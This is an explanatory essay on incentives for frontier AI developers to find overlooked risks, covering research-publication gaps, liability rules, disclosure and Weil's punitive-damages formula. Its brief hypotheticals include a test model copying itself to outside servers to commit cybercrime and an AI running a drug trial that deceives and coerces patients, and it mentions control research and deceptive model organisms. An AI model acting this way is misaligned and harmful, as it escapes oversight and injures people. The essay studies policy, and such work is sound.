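# Incentives for AI developers to find and fix overlooked risks

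## What AI developers overlook, and why

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. All three employ researchers to study how their models might cause harm, and they publish some of the findings. Some risks have whole teams and a steady stream of papers, while others have almost no one working on them. Researchers who have counted the papers suspect that commercial interest explains much of the difference.

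Economists, lawyers and governments have proposed many ways to change this. A state can make developers pay for the harm they cause, require them to carry insurance, require them to test their models and fine them if they don't, or offer them tax credits for safety work. It can also protect firms and employees who report problems. Developers can pay outsiders for each flaw they discover, and independent groups can publish safety ratings for customers and investors. All of these are incentives, meaning rewards or penalties that change what is in a company's financial interest. But some, such as fines and lawsuits, may lead a company to manage the risks it has already identified more carefully without giving it a reason to look for others.

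### What counts as an omission

Here, an omission is a risk that a developer could have found or reduced at reasonable cost but did not. The plainest kind is an unmitigated risk, which the developer knows about but does not address. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of persuasion, where developers acknowledge in their system cards (the documents they publish about a new model) that the model may be able to manipulate people, but describe no matching safeguard.

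An untested risk is one that a feasible test would reveal if someone ran it. For example, a company that tests each of its models alone will miss problems that arise only when many systems interact. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) cite the 2010 "flash crash" in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. Trading algorithms interacted in ways that helped to briefly wipe roughly a trillion dollars off the stock market, without any one of them having to malfunction.

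Some risks cannot yet be found, either because they will appear only in models more capable than any that exist or because no one has invented a test for them. Strictly, these fall outside the definition of overlooked risks, since no reasonable expense would have uncovered them.

Incentives work most easily on unmitigated risks. The developer already knows what is wrong, so it is enough to make inaction cost more than repair. Untested risks are harder, because the developer has to spend money on a search that may find nothing, or may find something it would rather not know. For risks that nobody could have found, incentives can only pay for research that makes them testable, since no penalty can force a discovery that science does not yet allow. Developers do much of this research themselves, so a company that neglects it can keep a danger undiscoverable for years and then truthfully say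 that no test existed.

### What the published research leaves out

Delaney and colleagues made an early attempt to identify gaps in developers' safety research. They collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and placed each in the best-fitting of eleven categories. Of these papers, 39% were about human feedback, which means training a model on people's judgements of its answers. Another 24% were about mechanistic interpretability, which means trying to translate the numbers inside a model into concepts a person can read. Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs accounted for 13%, and tests for dangerous capabilities and tendencies for 11%.

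Only 3% of the papers dealt with safety by design, which looks for kinds of AI that allow stronger guarantees than testing can give. One paper (1%) concerned "model organisms" of misalignment, which are fairly simple models that researchers build to deceive or misbehave so that they can study the behavior. The search found no papers on multi-agent safety, which concerns the dangers that arise between AI systems, or on control, which tries to keep a model harmless even if it is inclined to act against its developer's wishes.

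To explain this, Delaney and colleagues considered three incentives: reputation, regulation and usefulness. Human feedback does well on all three because it makes a chatbot less likely to insult its users, helps it avoid output that may be illegal and, most importantly, makes it more helpful and so easier to sell. Model organisms do badly on all three. News that a company has built a deceptive model may alarm the public, the results may lead to new rules, and a company that can be shown to have known of a flaw may be easier to hold legally liable when something goes wrong. Companies also have little reputational incentive to prevent multi-agent failures, because outsiders cannot easily tell who is at fault when harm arises between two companies' systems.

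The account is persuasive, but it rests on the three researchers' reasoning about incentives, not on evidence of how the companies decided. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that its values and history may explain this better than profit does. The count also misses unpublished research, some of which companies have good reason to withhold, because publishing a defence against misuse helps people trying to defeat it. The "none" for multi-agent safety overstates the gap, because the search rules left out relevant work that Google DeepMind had published, including a set of tests for cooperation called Melting Pot.

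Those figures are now out of date. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, a survey of the field by the group Arb Research, lists 22 outputs on control for that year and 24 under two headings on aligning multiple AIs. It lists 17 more on "emergent misalignment", the finding that training a model on one narrow piece of bad behaviour can make it misbehave broadly, which is closely related to model-organism work. Guaranteed-safe AI, a form of safety by design, still had only five. Delaney and colleagues had expected control to grow, and had predicted that model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design might progress slowly without outside money. The new counts include universities and non-profits, so they can't be used to check whether those predictions were right about the companies. The counts are also rough, as a reader whose group's work appears in the survey reported that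 the titles listed for it were invented.

More papers on multi-agent safety have not yet made products safer. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), developers do not currently train agents based on language models to handle strategic interactions with competing or hostile agents, and academic techniques for this have not yet reached frontier systems. People already use such agents to trade in financial markets. Developers also have few safety staff to spare for neglected topics. Arb Research estimated from public information that the safety team made up less than 5% of the workforce at each of five large AI companies.

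Strauss and colleagues looked for a different gap, in research on what happens once people are using a product. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (the three above, plus Meta and Microsoft) and six American universities. They used keywords and then a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. They also searched all the titles and abstracts for words related to high-risk uses and problems, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, copyright and factual error. Each institution received credit for a paper in proportion to its share of the authors.

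By that measure, 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' touched on any of the high-risk areas. The companies had nine papers on medical settings to the universities' 53, eight on misinformation to their 53, and six on behavioural problems such as flattery and persuasion to their 16. Strauss and colleagues found no paper from either group on addiction to chatbots or on the relationships people form with them, although families had by then sued Character.ai, which makes companion chatbots, over teenagers who harmed themselves.

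Newer counts show similar gaps. *Whose Safety?* (2026) covers 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025, 72% of them on interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to expose its faults) or alignment training. Only 0.8% use evidence from deployed systems, and 0.4% audit one. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 for work on threats to users' thinking and mental health. They found ten, including two on addiction and none on deskilling, the loss of abilities that people hand over to a machine.

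Keyword searches miss papers that use other words, and a company may test for a problem without publishing the results, so a missing paper does not prove that the company overlooked the problem. Why companies overlook risks is even less certain. Universities have no chatbot to sell, yet their 6% is barely better than the companies' 4%. Safety also makes up a larger share of the companies' output than of the universities', 16% against 12%, so the profit motive cannot be the only reason. Strauss and colleagues point to limited access to data. The companies hold the records of how people use their products, and outsiders rarely see them because they may contain evidence of bias or manipulation that would help a plaintiff. Strauss and colleagues also blame a preoccupation with remote catastrophes, which are the risks that Delaney and colleagues want companies to study more. Chalkidis and Søgaard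 add that academics follow industry's lead, and that everyone prefers problems that show up in a single piece of text, such as a slur. Dependence on a chatbot shows only over months of conversation, and a company that earns money from use has little reason to look for it.

### Why developers spend too little on safety

Economists start from a simple benchmark. A firm should go on adding precautions until the next dollar spent prevents less than a dollar of expected harm. If a danger has probability *p* and would cause harm *L*, then removing it is worth *p × L* to society. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, catalogues the reasons why firms fall short of the benchmark; Trout works for a company that insures AI risks and so has a stake in the subject, but the catalogue draws on a long economic literature. A rough formula brings several of the reasons together. To the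 developer, removing the same danger is worth

*d × q × (s × L or A, whichever is smaller)*

Here *s* is the share of the harm the developer would have to bear, *A* is the value of everything it owns, *d* is a discount for future costs, and *q* is its managers' estimate of the probability.

The share *s* is usually below one because much of the harm is an externality, meaning that it falls on people other than the firm that causes it. Customers who get hurt can take their business elsewhere, which gives a firm some reason to protect them, but people who were never customers can't do this. In Trout's example, a model still under test copies itself to outside servers and commits cybercrimes there, and the victims need never have bought anything from the developer. A firm may also invest too little in safety because others receive part of the benefit without paying for it. *Market Incentives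 for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this problem for a company that supplies a language model to several competing firms, which build products on it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which drew on 272 experts, concludes that voluntary action by developers will not suffice.

Developers have even less reason to look for overlooked risks when rivals can copy their work. Suppose a new test would cost $10 million to develop and would save each of five developers $4 million in accidents. The test is worth developing, since it would save them $20 million in total. But a developer that pays for it alone loses $6 million, while the other four read the paper and save $4 million each, so all five wait. Trout thinks safety research is especially prone to this problem because most of the cost comes at the start and the results spread easily.

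Competition also discourages safety work, because time and computing power spent on safety are not spent on getting ahead. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, argues that chips running safety research can neither serve customers nor train a stronger model. But in Tsoy's model, competition among the firms that build the products generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure to race into parts due to the contest, discounting and the externality, and the last two would tempt a developer to hurry even if it had no rivals.

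The limit *A* matters when a disaster would cost more than the firm owns. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. Because it cannot pay in full, the threat of having to pay does not fully deter it. A company worth $5 billion has no more to lose from a $20 billion accident than from a $5 billion one. This problem applies more to a start-up than to Google.

The discount *d* reflects how long managers stay. Executives hold a post for a few years and report profits every quarter, so a precaution against a once-in-fifty-years accident will probably show up in their results only as an expense. Trout cites sociological studies in which managers resisted safety spending for reasons like these.

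That leaves *q*, the believed probability. Psychologists have found that people either exaggerate very small probabilities or round them down to zero. Most of the evidence comes from consumers deciding whether to buy insurance, but Trout reports that studies of managers show the same biases, and that older firms in industries that have already had a catastrophe handle small probabilities better. Frontier AI companies are young, and many of their founders are optimists.

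These shortfalls multiply. Suppose a danger has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $20 billion of harm, so society should pay up to $20 million to remove it. The developer is liable for half the harm but has only $5 billion in assets. Its managers think the danger is half as likely as it is, and they discount future losses by a fifth. Removing the danger is then worth $2 million to them. The numbers are invented, but none of the individual errors is extreme.

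### Penalties after harm and duties before it

The law can intervene before or after harm occurs. An after-the-fact rule imposes a consequence once harm has happened, usually an order to pay damages. Under negligence, the developer pays only if it caused the harm by failing to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays for the harm it caused, however careful it was. A before-the-fact rule, such as a duty to test a model before release, applies whether or not anyone gets hurt. Aviation and medicine rely on both kinds of rule, and *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes the equivalents for AI as "nascent or absent".

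Damages work by raising *s*, the share of the harm that the developer bears. That may be enough to get an unmitigated risk fixed. But if managers have rounded *q* down to zero for an untested risk, the product is zero however large the damages, and the firm will not pay to look for the risk. Negligence is also weak here because, when no developer runs a certain test, a victim will struggle to persuade a court that a reasonable developer would have run it. A duty to test applies whatever managers believe, but it covers only the tests its drafters thought to require, and they may have overlooked the same dangers as the developers.

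## How legal rules affect whether a firm looks for risks

Economists usually analyse accidents as if everyone already knew how dangerous an activity was. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, gives a typical example. An accident would cost its victims 100. Its probability is 15% if the injurer takes no care, 10% with moderate care, which costs 3, and 8% with great care, which costs 6. Moderate care is best for society, because the care and the expected harm total 13, against 15 with no care and 14 with great care. An injurer that never has to pay for accidents will take no care. Under strict liability the injurer pays for the harm as well as the care, so its costs are the same as society's and it chooses moderate care.

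An injurer can only make this calculation if it knows the percentages, and a developer with a new AI model often doesn't. Ten years earlier, Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, had dealt with this problem by having the firm first choose whether to pay for information about the danger, and then choose how much care to take based on what it has learned.

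Information is worth paying for only if it might change what the firm does. In *Liability for Unknown Risks*, Faure, Visscher and Weber describe two ways this can happen. The research may show that the activity is safer than the firm thought, so the firm can save money on precautions. Or it may show that the activity is more dangerous, so the firm can take extra precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent. The research is worthwhile for society if these savings, each multiplied by its probability, add up to more than the research costs.

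### A worked example

Suppose a developer is about to release an AI model that has a 10% chance of being hazardous. If it is hazardous, it has a 10% chance of causing a $1,000 million accident. A $2 million test would show for certain whether the hazard is there, and a $20 million fix would remove it. All amounts below are in millions of dollars.

If the developer releases the model as it is, the expected harm is 0.1 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 10. Fixing the model without testing it costs 20. Testing it, and fixing it only if the test finds the hazard, costs 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 4 on average. This is the best choice for society, and it saves 6 compared with releasing the model as it is.

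More generally, let *h* be the chance that the model is hazardous, *r* the chance of an accident if it is, *L* the loss, *t* the cost of the test and *f* the cost of the fix. Testing is better than releasing the model untested when

*t < h × (r × L − f)*

Here the right-hand side is 0.1 × (100 − 20) = 8, so the test is worth running if it costs less than 8. The test has value only if it finds that the model is unsafe, because a developer that hadn't tested would not have bought the fix, and so saves nothing by learning that the model is safe.

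Strict liability makes the developer test, because the developer expects to pay 10 if it doesn't and 4 if it does. Strict liability also avoids wasteful testing. If the test cost 9, testing and fixing would cost 11, so the developer would rather risk the damages, which is also cheaper for society.

Under negligence, the result depends on what courts expect a firm to know. Suppose they judge a firm's care only by what it actually knew. A developer that has not tested knows only that there is a 10% chance of a hazard. Spending 20 to prevent an expected harm of 10 would be a waste, so leaving out the fix is reasonable, and the developer owes nothing even after a billion-dollar accident. If it tests and finds the hazard, it knows that a fix costing 20 would prevent an expected harm of 100, and it must either pay for the fix or be liable. Testing therefore costs the developer 4 on average, while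 not testing costs it nothing, so it doesn't test.

Now suppose that courts hold the firm to what it should have known. Testing and fixing costs 4 and prevents 10 in harm, so a firm that skips the test is careless and has to pay for any accident. Those payments would again average 10, so the firm tests. Faure and colleagues also conclude from Shavell's model that courts should look at what an injurer ought to have known.

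| Rule | Expected cost of not testing | Expected cost of testing and fixing | Does the firm test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 0 | 4, or 2 if it leaves the hazard alone | No |
| Strict liability | 10 | 4 | Yes |
| Negligence judged by what the firm knew | 0 | 4 | No |
| Negligence with a duty to investigate | 10 | 4 | Yes |

Knowledge-based negligence still gives firms good reason to run tests that might excuse them from an expensive precaution. If the fix cost only 8, a reasonable developer would apply it without testing, because 8 is less than the expected harm of 10. A test costing 2 would let the developer skip the fix nine times out of ten, lowering its average cost to 2 + 0.1 × 8 = 2.8, so it would test even under this rule. Testing for overlooked risks rarely saves money this way. Nobody takes precautions against a danger that nobody has considered, so a test can only add to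 the firm's costs.

### What courts expect firms to know

Legal systems use all of these rules. Allenbach and Zeckhauser (2026), in *The Shaping of Information Flow in Law and Life*, give examples from American law. Some environmental statutes make companies clean up hazardous waste whether or not they knew about it. At the other extreme, courts have sometimes accepted ignorance of the requirement as an excuse for not reporting foreign income. *The T.J. Hooper*, a well-known 1932 case, falls between the two. Tugboats lost their cargo in a storm. The owners had not fitted radios, which would have warned them of the weather, and the court made them pay because they should have known.

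Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, courts also treat people who deliberately avoid confirming a strong suspicion as if they had known. In 2011 the US Supreme Court applied it to a company that had avoided checking whether a rival held a patent. The doctrine stops the most obvious ways of staying ignorant, but it requires a strong suspicion. It may therefore not cover a developer that sees a 10% chance of a hazard, and it doesn't cover one that has never thought about the hazard.

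In principle, American product law tends to judge a firm by what it should have known. According to the law article *Who Knew?*, a manufacturer in all but a handful of states is liable for failing to warn only if the hazard was known or knowable when it made the product. But courts have been reluctant to treat the failure to test as a wrong in itself. Bexis (2010), a legal blogger who considers the idea "misbegotten", compiled a list of decisions rejecting it, starting with a 1972 Iowa case. In those courts a victim must show that the product was defective or lacked a warning, which may require the research that the manufacturer didn't do. Wagner's *Choosing Ignorance* (1997) argues that manufacturers can therefore generally avoid liability by doing no research.

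To enforce a duty to investigate, a court has to decide after an accident how much investigation would have been reasonable before it. Faure and colleagues warn that if judges rely on hindsight, firms may do too much research to protect themselves. In a related argument, Kaplow and Shavell argued in 1992 that information that helps a firm meet the standard of care can be worth more to the firm than to society. This is because a firm that meets the standard escapes all liability, even for the accidents that careful firms still have. But in a negligence ruling, the court explains what the firm should have done, and other firms can learn from the explanation. Under strict liability, a court can order payment without working out what the firm should have done.

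### When strict liability is not enough

In the example, strict liability works because the developer expects to pay for all the harm. If it can pay only 300, its expected payment without testing is 0.1 × 0.1 × 300 = 3. This is less than the 4 it would spend on testing and fixing, so it doesn't test. The same happens to a much richer company if victims can trace only 30% of the harm to it. Damages above the victims' loss could make up for the untraced harm, but they have no effect on a firm that already can't pay the full loss.

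Yet the same developer would fix the hazard if it already knew about it, because the fix costs 20 and the expected loss without it is 0.1 × 300 = 30. The developer will fix a known hazard if it stands to lose more than 200, but it will search for an unknown one only if it stands to lose more than 400. Between those two figures, strict liability gives it a reason to fix the hazards it has found but no reason to look for others.

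This gap exists because the developer pays for every test but finds a hazard in only one in ten. The gap grows as hazards become rarer. If only 4% of such models were hazardous, the test would still be worth running, since testing and fixing would cost 2.8 on average and prevent 4 in expected harm. But the developer would run the test only if it stood to lose more than 700, while 200 would still be enough to make it fix a hazard it knew about.

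Managers who underestimate small probabilities may also skip the test. Even a developer liable for the full 1,000 will run it only if its managers think the chance of a hazard is above 2.5%.

In *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014) show that liability insurance can also make ignorance more attractive. In their model, the potential injurer dislikes uncertainty and can buy insurance at a fair price. For example, an untested developer could buy full cover for a fixed premium of 10. If it tested, it would have a 90% chance of paying 2 and a 10% chance of paying 22. Testing is much cheaper on average, but a sufficiently cautious firm might prefer the certain 10. Bajtelsmit and Thistle call the danger of learning that one's own costs are high "classification risk", and find that it can give information a negative value to the injurer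 even when the information is free. Large companies can absorb an unexpected bill of 22, so this probably matters less to them than to start-ups.

### How large a reward or fine would have to be

If courts judge negligence by what the firm knew, someone could still pay the developer to test. The test costs 2 and has a 10% chance of finding a hazard that will cost the developer 20 to fix, so looking costs it 4 on average, and the reward must be more than 4. A grant or tax credit that covered only the price of the test would leave the developer 2 worse off on average than if it had never looked.

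That assumes every firm that tests gets the reward, whatever it finds. If the reward goes only to firms that find a hazard, it must be more than 40, because the developer would collect it only one time in ten. The state could instead pay for the test and promise to pay for any fix. Measures that make a discovery less costly, such as lower penalties for companies that report their own problems, reduce the reward a firm needs.

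A fine for not testing must also be more than 4 if the regulator catches every developer that skips the test. If it catches half of them, the fine must be more than 8, and if it catches one in ten, more than 40. Both rewards and fines depend on the regulator being able to recognise a real test, because otherwise the developer can run a cheap one that it expects to find nothing.

Even incomplete liability reduces the reward or fine needed to get a developer to test. Under strict liability, a developer that can pay only 300 expects to lose 3 if it doesn't test and 4 if it does. A reward of just over 1 for testing would be enough to change its choice, and so would a fine of just over 1 for not testing, if the developer was certain to pay it. Under knowledge-based negligence, the same developer would need a reward or fine of more than 4.

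A fine for causing harm works differently from a fine for failing to test. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a firm that must divide limited resources between developing a product and investigating its harms. The paper mentions OpenAI, which promised a fifth of its computing resources to a team working on long-term risks, did not provide them and later disbanded the team. In the model, the regulator can act only once the product is on the market. It can't fine the firm without proof of harm, but it may be able to ban the product as a precaution.

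Figueroa and colleagues work out which rules on fines, bans and investigations would lead the regulator to make the best decisions once the product is on sale. They find that the firm does not investigate at all under those rules. If the expected harm is moderate, the regulator allows products whose harm is unknown, so an investigation can only bring the firm a fine. If the expected harm is large, the regulator bans such products and imposes the highest possible fine when it has proof of harm. An investigation might then save the firm from a ban, but the fine would take all its profit. To make the firm investigate, the rules have to lead to worse decisions once the product is on sale. For example, the regulator could be allowed to ban products whose harm is unproven even when the expected harm is small, or fines could be capped when the expected harm is large.

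These results apply to products that a firm can't easily change once it finds the harm, such as asbestos or lead paint. An AI developer can often retrain a model or add a safeguard, so it has more to gain from finding a problem early. The analysis also assumes that everything the firm discovers becomes public, and the results could change substantially if firms can keep bad findings to themselves.

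### Why compulsory disclosure can reduce testing

Requiring companies to publish what they know about the dangers of their products lets customers take those dangers into account when deciding what to buy and how much to pay. But it also changes the value of testing to the company. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) shows this with a model in which firms decide whether to test a product before selling it.

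The analysis begins with firms that are not liable for harm. When disclosure is voluntary, a firm publishes a good test result and withholds a bad one. Customers are suspicious of silence, but they can't tell whether a silent firm is hiding a bad result or never tested. When disclosure is compulsory, a firm can no longer hide a bad result this way, so a bad result hurts the firm more, while a good one is worth as much as before. This makes testing less attractive, and fewer firms do it.

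In one example, a product costs nothing to make. A tenth of potential customers value it at 7 and the rest at 5. The harm it does to each buyer has a 25% chance of being 4 and a 75% chance of being 6. A test costs half the firms 0.2 and the other half 1.

With compulsory disclosure, customers of an untested product expect harm of 5.5. Only the tenth who value it at 7 will buy, at a price of 1.5, so the firm earns 0.15 per potential customer. If the firm tests and gets a good result, it can sell to everyone at a price of 1. If it gets a bad result, it can sell only to the tenth who value the product at 7, also at a price of 1, and earns 0.1. Weighted by how likely each result is, the firm's average income with testing is 0.325. Testing therefore adds 0.175, which is less than the cheapest test costs, so no firm tests.

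With voluntary disclosure, a firm that gets a bad result says nothing and earns 0.129 instead of 0.1. A firm that never tests also earns 0.129, down from 0.15, because customers suspect it of hiding a bad result. Testing therefore adds about 0.218 to a firm's earnings, so the firms that can test for 0.2 do so. Society is slightly better off than under compulsory disclosure (0.163 against 0.15), even though three-quarters of the firms that test find the greater harm and conceal it.

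Polinsky and Shavell also give an example in which the same firms test under both rules, and compulsory disclosure is better because customers make better choices. They could not find a simple condition that separates such cases from those where secrecy is better. Their firms also choose precautions before testing, so the analysis leaves out the main reason to want a developer to test, which is that a bad result can lead to a repair.

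Under a negligence rule, firms in the model take the required care and so never have to pay damages. Customers bear the harm, and firms still have the same reason to avoid bad news. Strict liability removes that reason. Customers know that they will receive full compensation, so they no longer care how dangerous the product is, and publishing a bad result doesn't reduce the firm's sales. The firm still wants to know the danger because it affects the damages it will owe and therefore the price it should charge. This depends on compensation being complete. If a developer could pay only a fraction of its customers' losses, customers would want to know the risk, and the developer would again have a reason not to find out.

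A firm may skip a test if competitors, as well as customers, could see the results. Allenbach and Zeckhauser describe a clean-energy start-up that could run a pilot project with a city before bidding for a contract. It expects to earn 125 if it bids without a pilot and 128 if it runs one and keeps the results private. If a competitor can get the results through a public-records request, the start-up expects to earn only 112 with a pilot, so it bids without one. AI developers might similarly worry that rivals, regulators or plaintiffs could obtain their results.

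Mandatory disclosure would not discourage testing if the state could also decide exactly what firms had to test. Polinsky and Shavell accept this, but they doubt that regulators know enough to choose the right tests. For example, American rules require bicycle makers to test their brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one.

### Dangers that nobody knew about

Scholars disagree about whether liability can affect how firms deal with dangers that nobody knew about when the firms acted. Schäfer and Ott argue that it can't make firms more careful, because nobody can base precautions on a danger they have never heard of. Calabresi and Klevorick argue that liability can still change how much care firms take. If courts will judge a firm by what science has learned by the time of the trial, the firm doesn't know what standard it will have to meet, so it may take too much care in the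 hope of escaping liability, or too little.

In their review of the disagreement, Faure and colleagues point out that Schäfer and Ott accept that liability can encourage research into whether a seemingly harmless activity is dangerous. The two sides therefore disagree about what a firm will do with the knowledge it has, but largely agree that liability can lead it to seek more. Whether liability leads a firm to seek more knowledge is the important question for a developer deciding whether to search for overlooked risks, and Schäfer and Ott's objection does not address it. Other economists quoted in the review add that manufacturers are usually the first to notice signs of a new danger in their products.

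The stronger argument against such liability is that it may drive useful products off the market. A firm that can't estimate what it will owe may stop selling the product, or keep selling an older and more dangerous one whose risks it understands. Manufacturers of a swine flu vaccine refused to sell it until the US government agreed to take their place as defendant in any lawsuit.

Legislators have often responded to this worry with a development-risk defence, which frees a producer from liability for dangers that no one could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. The European Union included one in its 1985 Product Liability Directive but allowed member states to leave it out. When Faure and colleagues wrote, only Luxembourg and Finland had left it out for all products. Spain had left it out for food and medicines, and France for products derived from the human body.

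Faure and colleagues would allow the defence only if finding the danger would have cost more than it was worth. This is stricter than asking whether scientists already knew about the danger. In the worked example, suppose that no laboratory has ever run the test, but the developer could have devised and run it for 2. The test is worth up to 8, so the developer should be liable, but it should have a defence if developing the test would have cost 50. However, a court would have to estimate the cost of research that nobody had done, probably with the developer as its best source of information.

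Some harm would still be unknowable, because it appears only after people have begun to use the product. Lee, in *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk* (2026), finds that strict liability can lead the seller to test too much or too little for such harm. The seller may test too much, and in secret, because if it learns before the public does that the product is harmful, it can withdraw or try to fix the product, making it less likely that anyone will discover the harm to early customers. Suppose that it would owe those customers 50 if the harm were discovered, and that a quiet withdrawal would cut the chance of discovery from 80% to 20%. The seller would save 30 on average, but this part of its gain does not benefit society, because the customers have already been harmed and go without compensation.

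The seller may also test too little, because an employee might leak a bad result. Ordinary damages can't correct both problems. Lee finds that strict liability would produce the right amount of testing only with punitive damages tailored to each case, which would be hard for a court to set. Immunity for the unknowable harm is simpler. If the seller owes the early customers nothing, it has no reason to conceal what happened to them and less reason to fear a leak.

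This is a good argument for immunity when nothing the seller could have done would have revealed the harm earlier. It is much weaker for AI developers, who can keep a danger untestable by not doing the research needed to test for it. Immunity for every danger that had no test would give them the same incentives as knowledge-based negligence, where looking costs 4 and not looking costs nothing.

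## Making developers pay for the harm they cause

A government that writes safety rules has to know which dangers the rules should cover. If it makes developers pay for harm instead, it can leave that question to them. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, considers this a key advantage of liability. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he points out that most of the expertise is inside the leading companies, and that even they don't yet know how to build safe systems. A developer that will have to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to use its expertise to look for risks, including ones no regulator has thought of. It may also hold a model back for six months until there are better tools for inspecting it.

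Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability deals directly with the core problem of frontier AI. Some lawyers instead think lawsuits should mainly fill gaps until regulators are ready. Weil would also accept safety rules, as long as they didn't take away the right to sue.

### Strict liability for dangerous AI

In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil argues that American law falls short because victims have to prove negligence and courts can rarely award punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss. Weil wants to change both.

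American courts apply strict liability to activities they consider abnormally dangerous, such as blasting with dynamite. These activities are uncommon and can do great harm even when people carry them out carefully. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, puts developing frontier AI in the same group. If a model behaves dangerously in a way that current science could neither predict nor prevent, Weil thinks a negligence suit would fail because the court could not name a precaution the developer should have taken. Even when a developer has skipped an obvious test, the victim must show that the test would have prevented the injury, which is hard when nobody can trace how the model works.

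The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) presents a model bill based on the same idea. It would make developers strictly liable when an AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations causes a catastrophe. The bill defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over 12 months. Developers that release a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model, which let anyone run and modify it) would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. They could not use contracts to pass the cost on to their customers.

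The bill leaves existing law unchanged below those thresholds, so the victim of a smaller accident might still have to prove negligence. Weil's proposal would have most of its effect in these smaller cases.

### Charging for catastrophes that have not happened

A company that killed a million people could not pay for the harm, and after human extinction nobody would be left to bring a lawsuit. Weil therefore proposes making developers pay for the risk of such disasters before they happen. When a model causes a smaller accident that could have gone much worse, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe the developer risked.

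Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part. Some of them fall ill and sue. The developer was lucky that the system revealed its faults in this way, since it had no way of being sure that they wouldn't show up in something far worse. Each patient's punitive damages, *S*, would be

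*S = N × (C<sub>P</sub> / C<sub>T</sub>) × (E<sub>P</sub> / E<sub>A</sub>)*

*N* is the expected harm that is too large to compensate. *C<sub>P</sub>* is the patient's own loss, and *C<sub>T</sub>* is all compensable harm the developer should have expected. *E<sub>P</sub>* measures how much preventing this kind of injury would also prevent a catastrophe. If precautions that halve the injuries would cut the risk of catastrophe by 30%, *E<sub>P</sub>* is 0.6. *E<sub>A</sub>* is the average of this measure over all compensable harm.

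Suppose that releasing the system carried a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, so *N* is $1 billion. The developer should also have expected $50 million of compensable injuries, $30 million from deception and coercion and $20 million from ordinary dosing mistakes. Precautions against deception would do a lot to prevent a catastrophe, with an *E<sub>P</sub>* of 0.6, while precautions against dosing mistakes would do little, with an *E<sub>P</sub>* of 0.1. The average *E<sub>P</sub>*, weighted by the dollar amount of each kind of injury, is 0.4.

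A coerced patient with injuries worth $2 million would receive punitive damages of 1,000 × 2/50 × 0.6/0.4 = $60 million. A patient with the same injuries from a dosing mistake would receive 1,000 × 2/50 × 0.1/0.4 = $10 million. If all the expected injuries occurred, the developer would pay $900 million to the first group and $100 million to the second, which together equal the $1 billion risk it took.

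Such damages could lead a developer to look for hazards that it would have no reason to find under ordinary strict liability. In the earlier example, a developer that could pay only $300 million did not test its model. Suppose every hazardous model causes a small accident before a large one. A hazardous model's expected harm is $100 million, and the developer could afford punitive damages of that size. One model in ten is hazardous, so not testing would now cost the developer $10 million on average, compared with $4 million for testing and fixing.

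The formula has several weaknesses. One is that Weil suggests estimating *C<sub>T</sub>* from the harm the system actually did, which sets the damages too low if the accident was unlikely. If there was a one-in-ten chance that any patient would be hurt, the developer would pay $1 billion one time in ten, or $100 million on average, for a billion-dollar risk. To correct this, the court would have to make each award ten times larger, and the developer might not be able to pay.

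The estimate of *N* also depends on probabilities that experts dispute. Adding a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction to the example would raise *N* from $1 billion to $81 billion, even if the court counted only people alive today. Weil expects each side to bring its own experts, and argues that errors will not matter much if juries are as likely to guess too high as too low. Current law is another obstacle, because it allows punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the US Constitution limits how far they can exceed compensation. In 2003 the Supreme Court indicated that punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be acceptable, and the coerced patient's award is thirty times the compensation.

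The most serious problem is that a developer could prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil concedes this in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, but answers that the formula should heavily weight how closely each injury is connected to the larger danger. However, the weights only determine how the damages are divided among the victims. In the example, a developer that left the larger danger alone would still owe the full $1 billion if it halved the injuries, but nothing if it prevented them all. It would also owe nothing for a danger that causes no injuries before the catastrophe.

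### Harm that nobody traces

Courts have a separate reason to award extra damages when victims can trace only some of the harm to its source. Suppose that criminals use an AI model in a series of cyberattacks that each do $100 million of damage, and that victims can prove the model's involvement in only one of every four attacks. If the developer pays $100 million for each proven attack, it pays an average of $25 million per attack. To make it pay for all the damage, courts would have to award $400 million for each proven attack. In general, the right award is the loss divided by the chance that the developer will have to pay.

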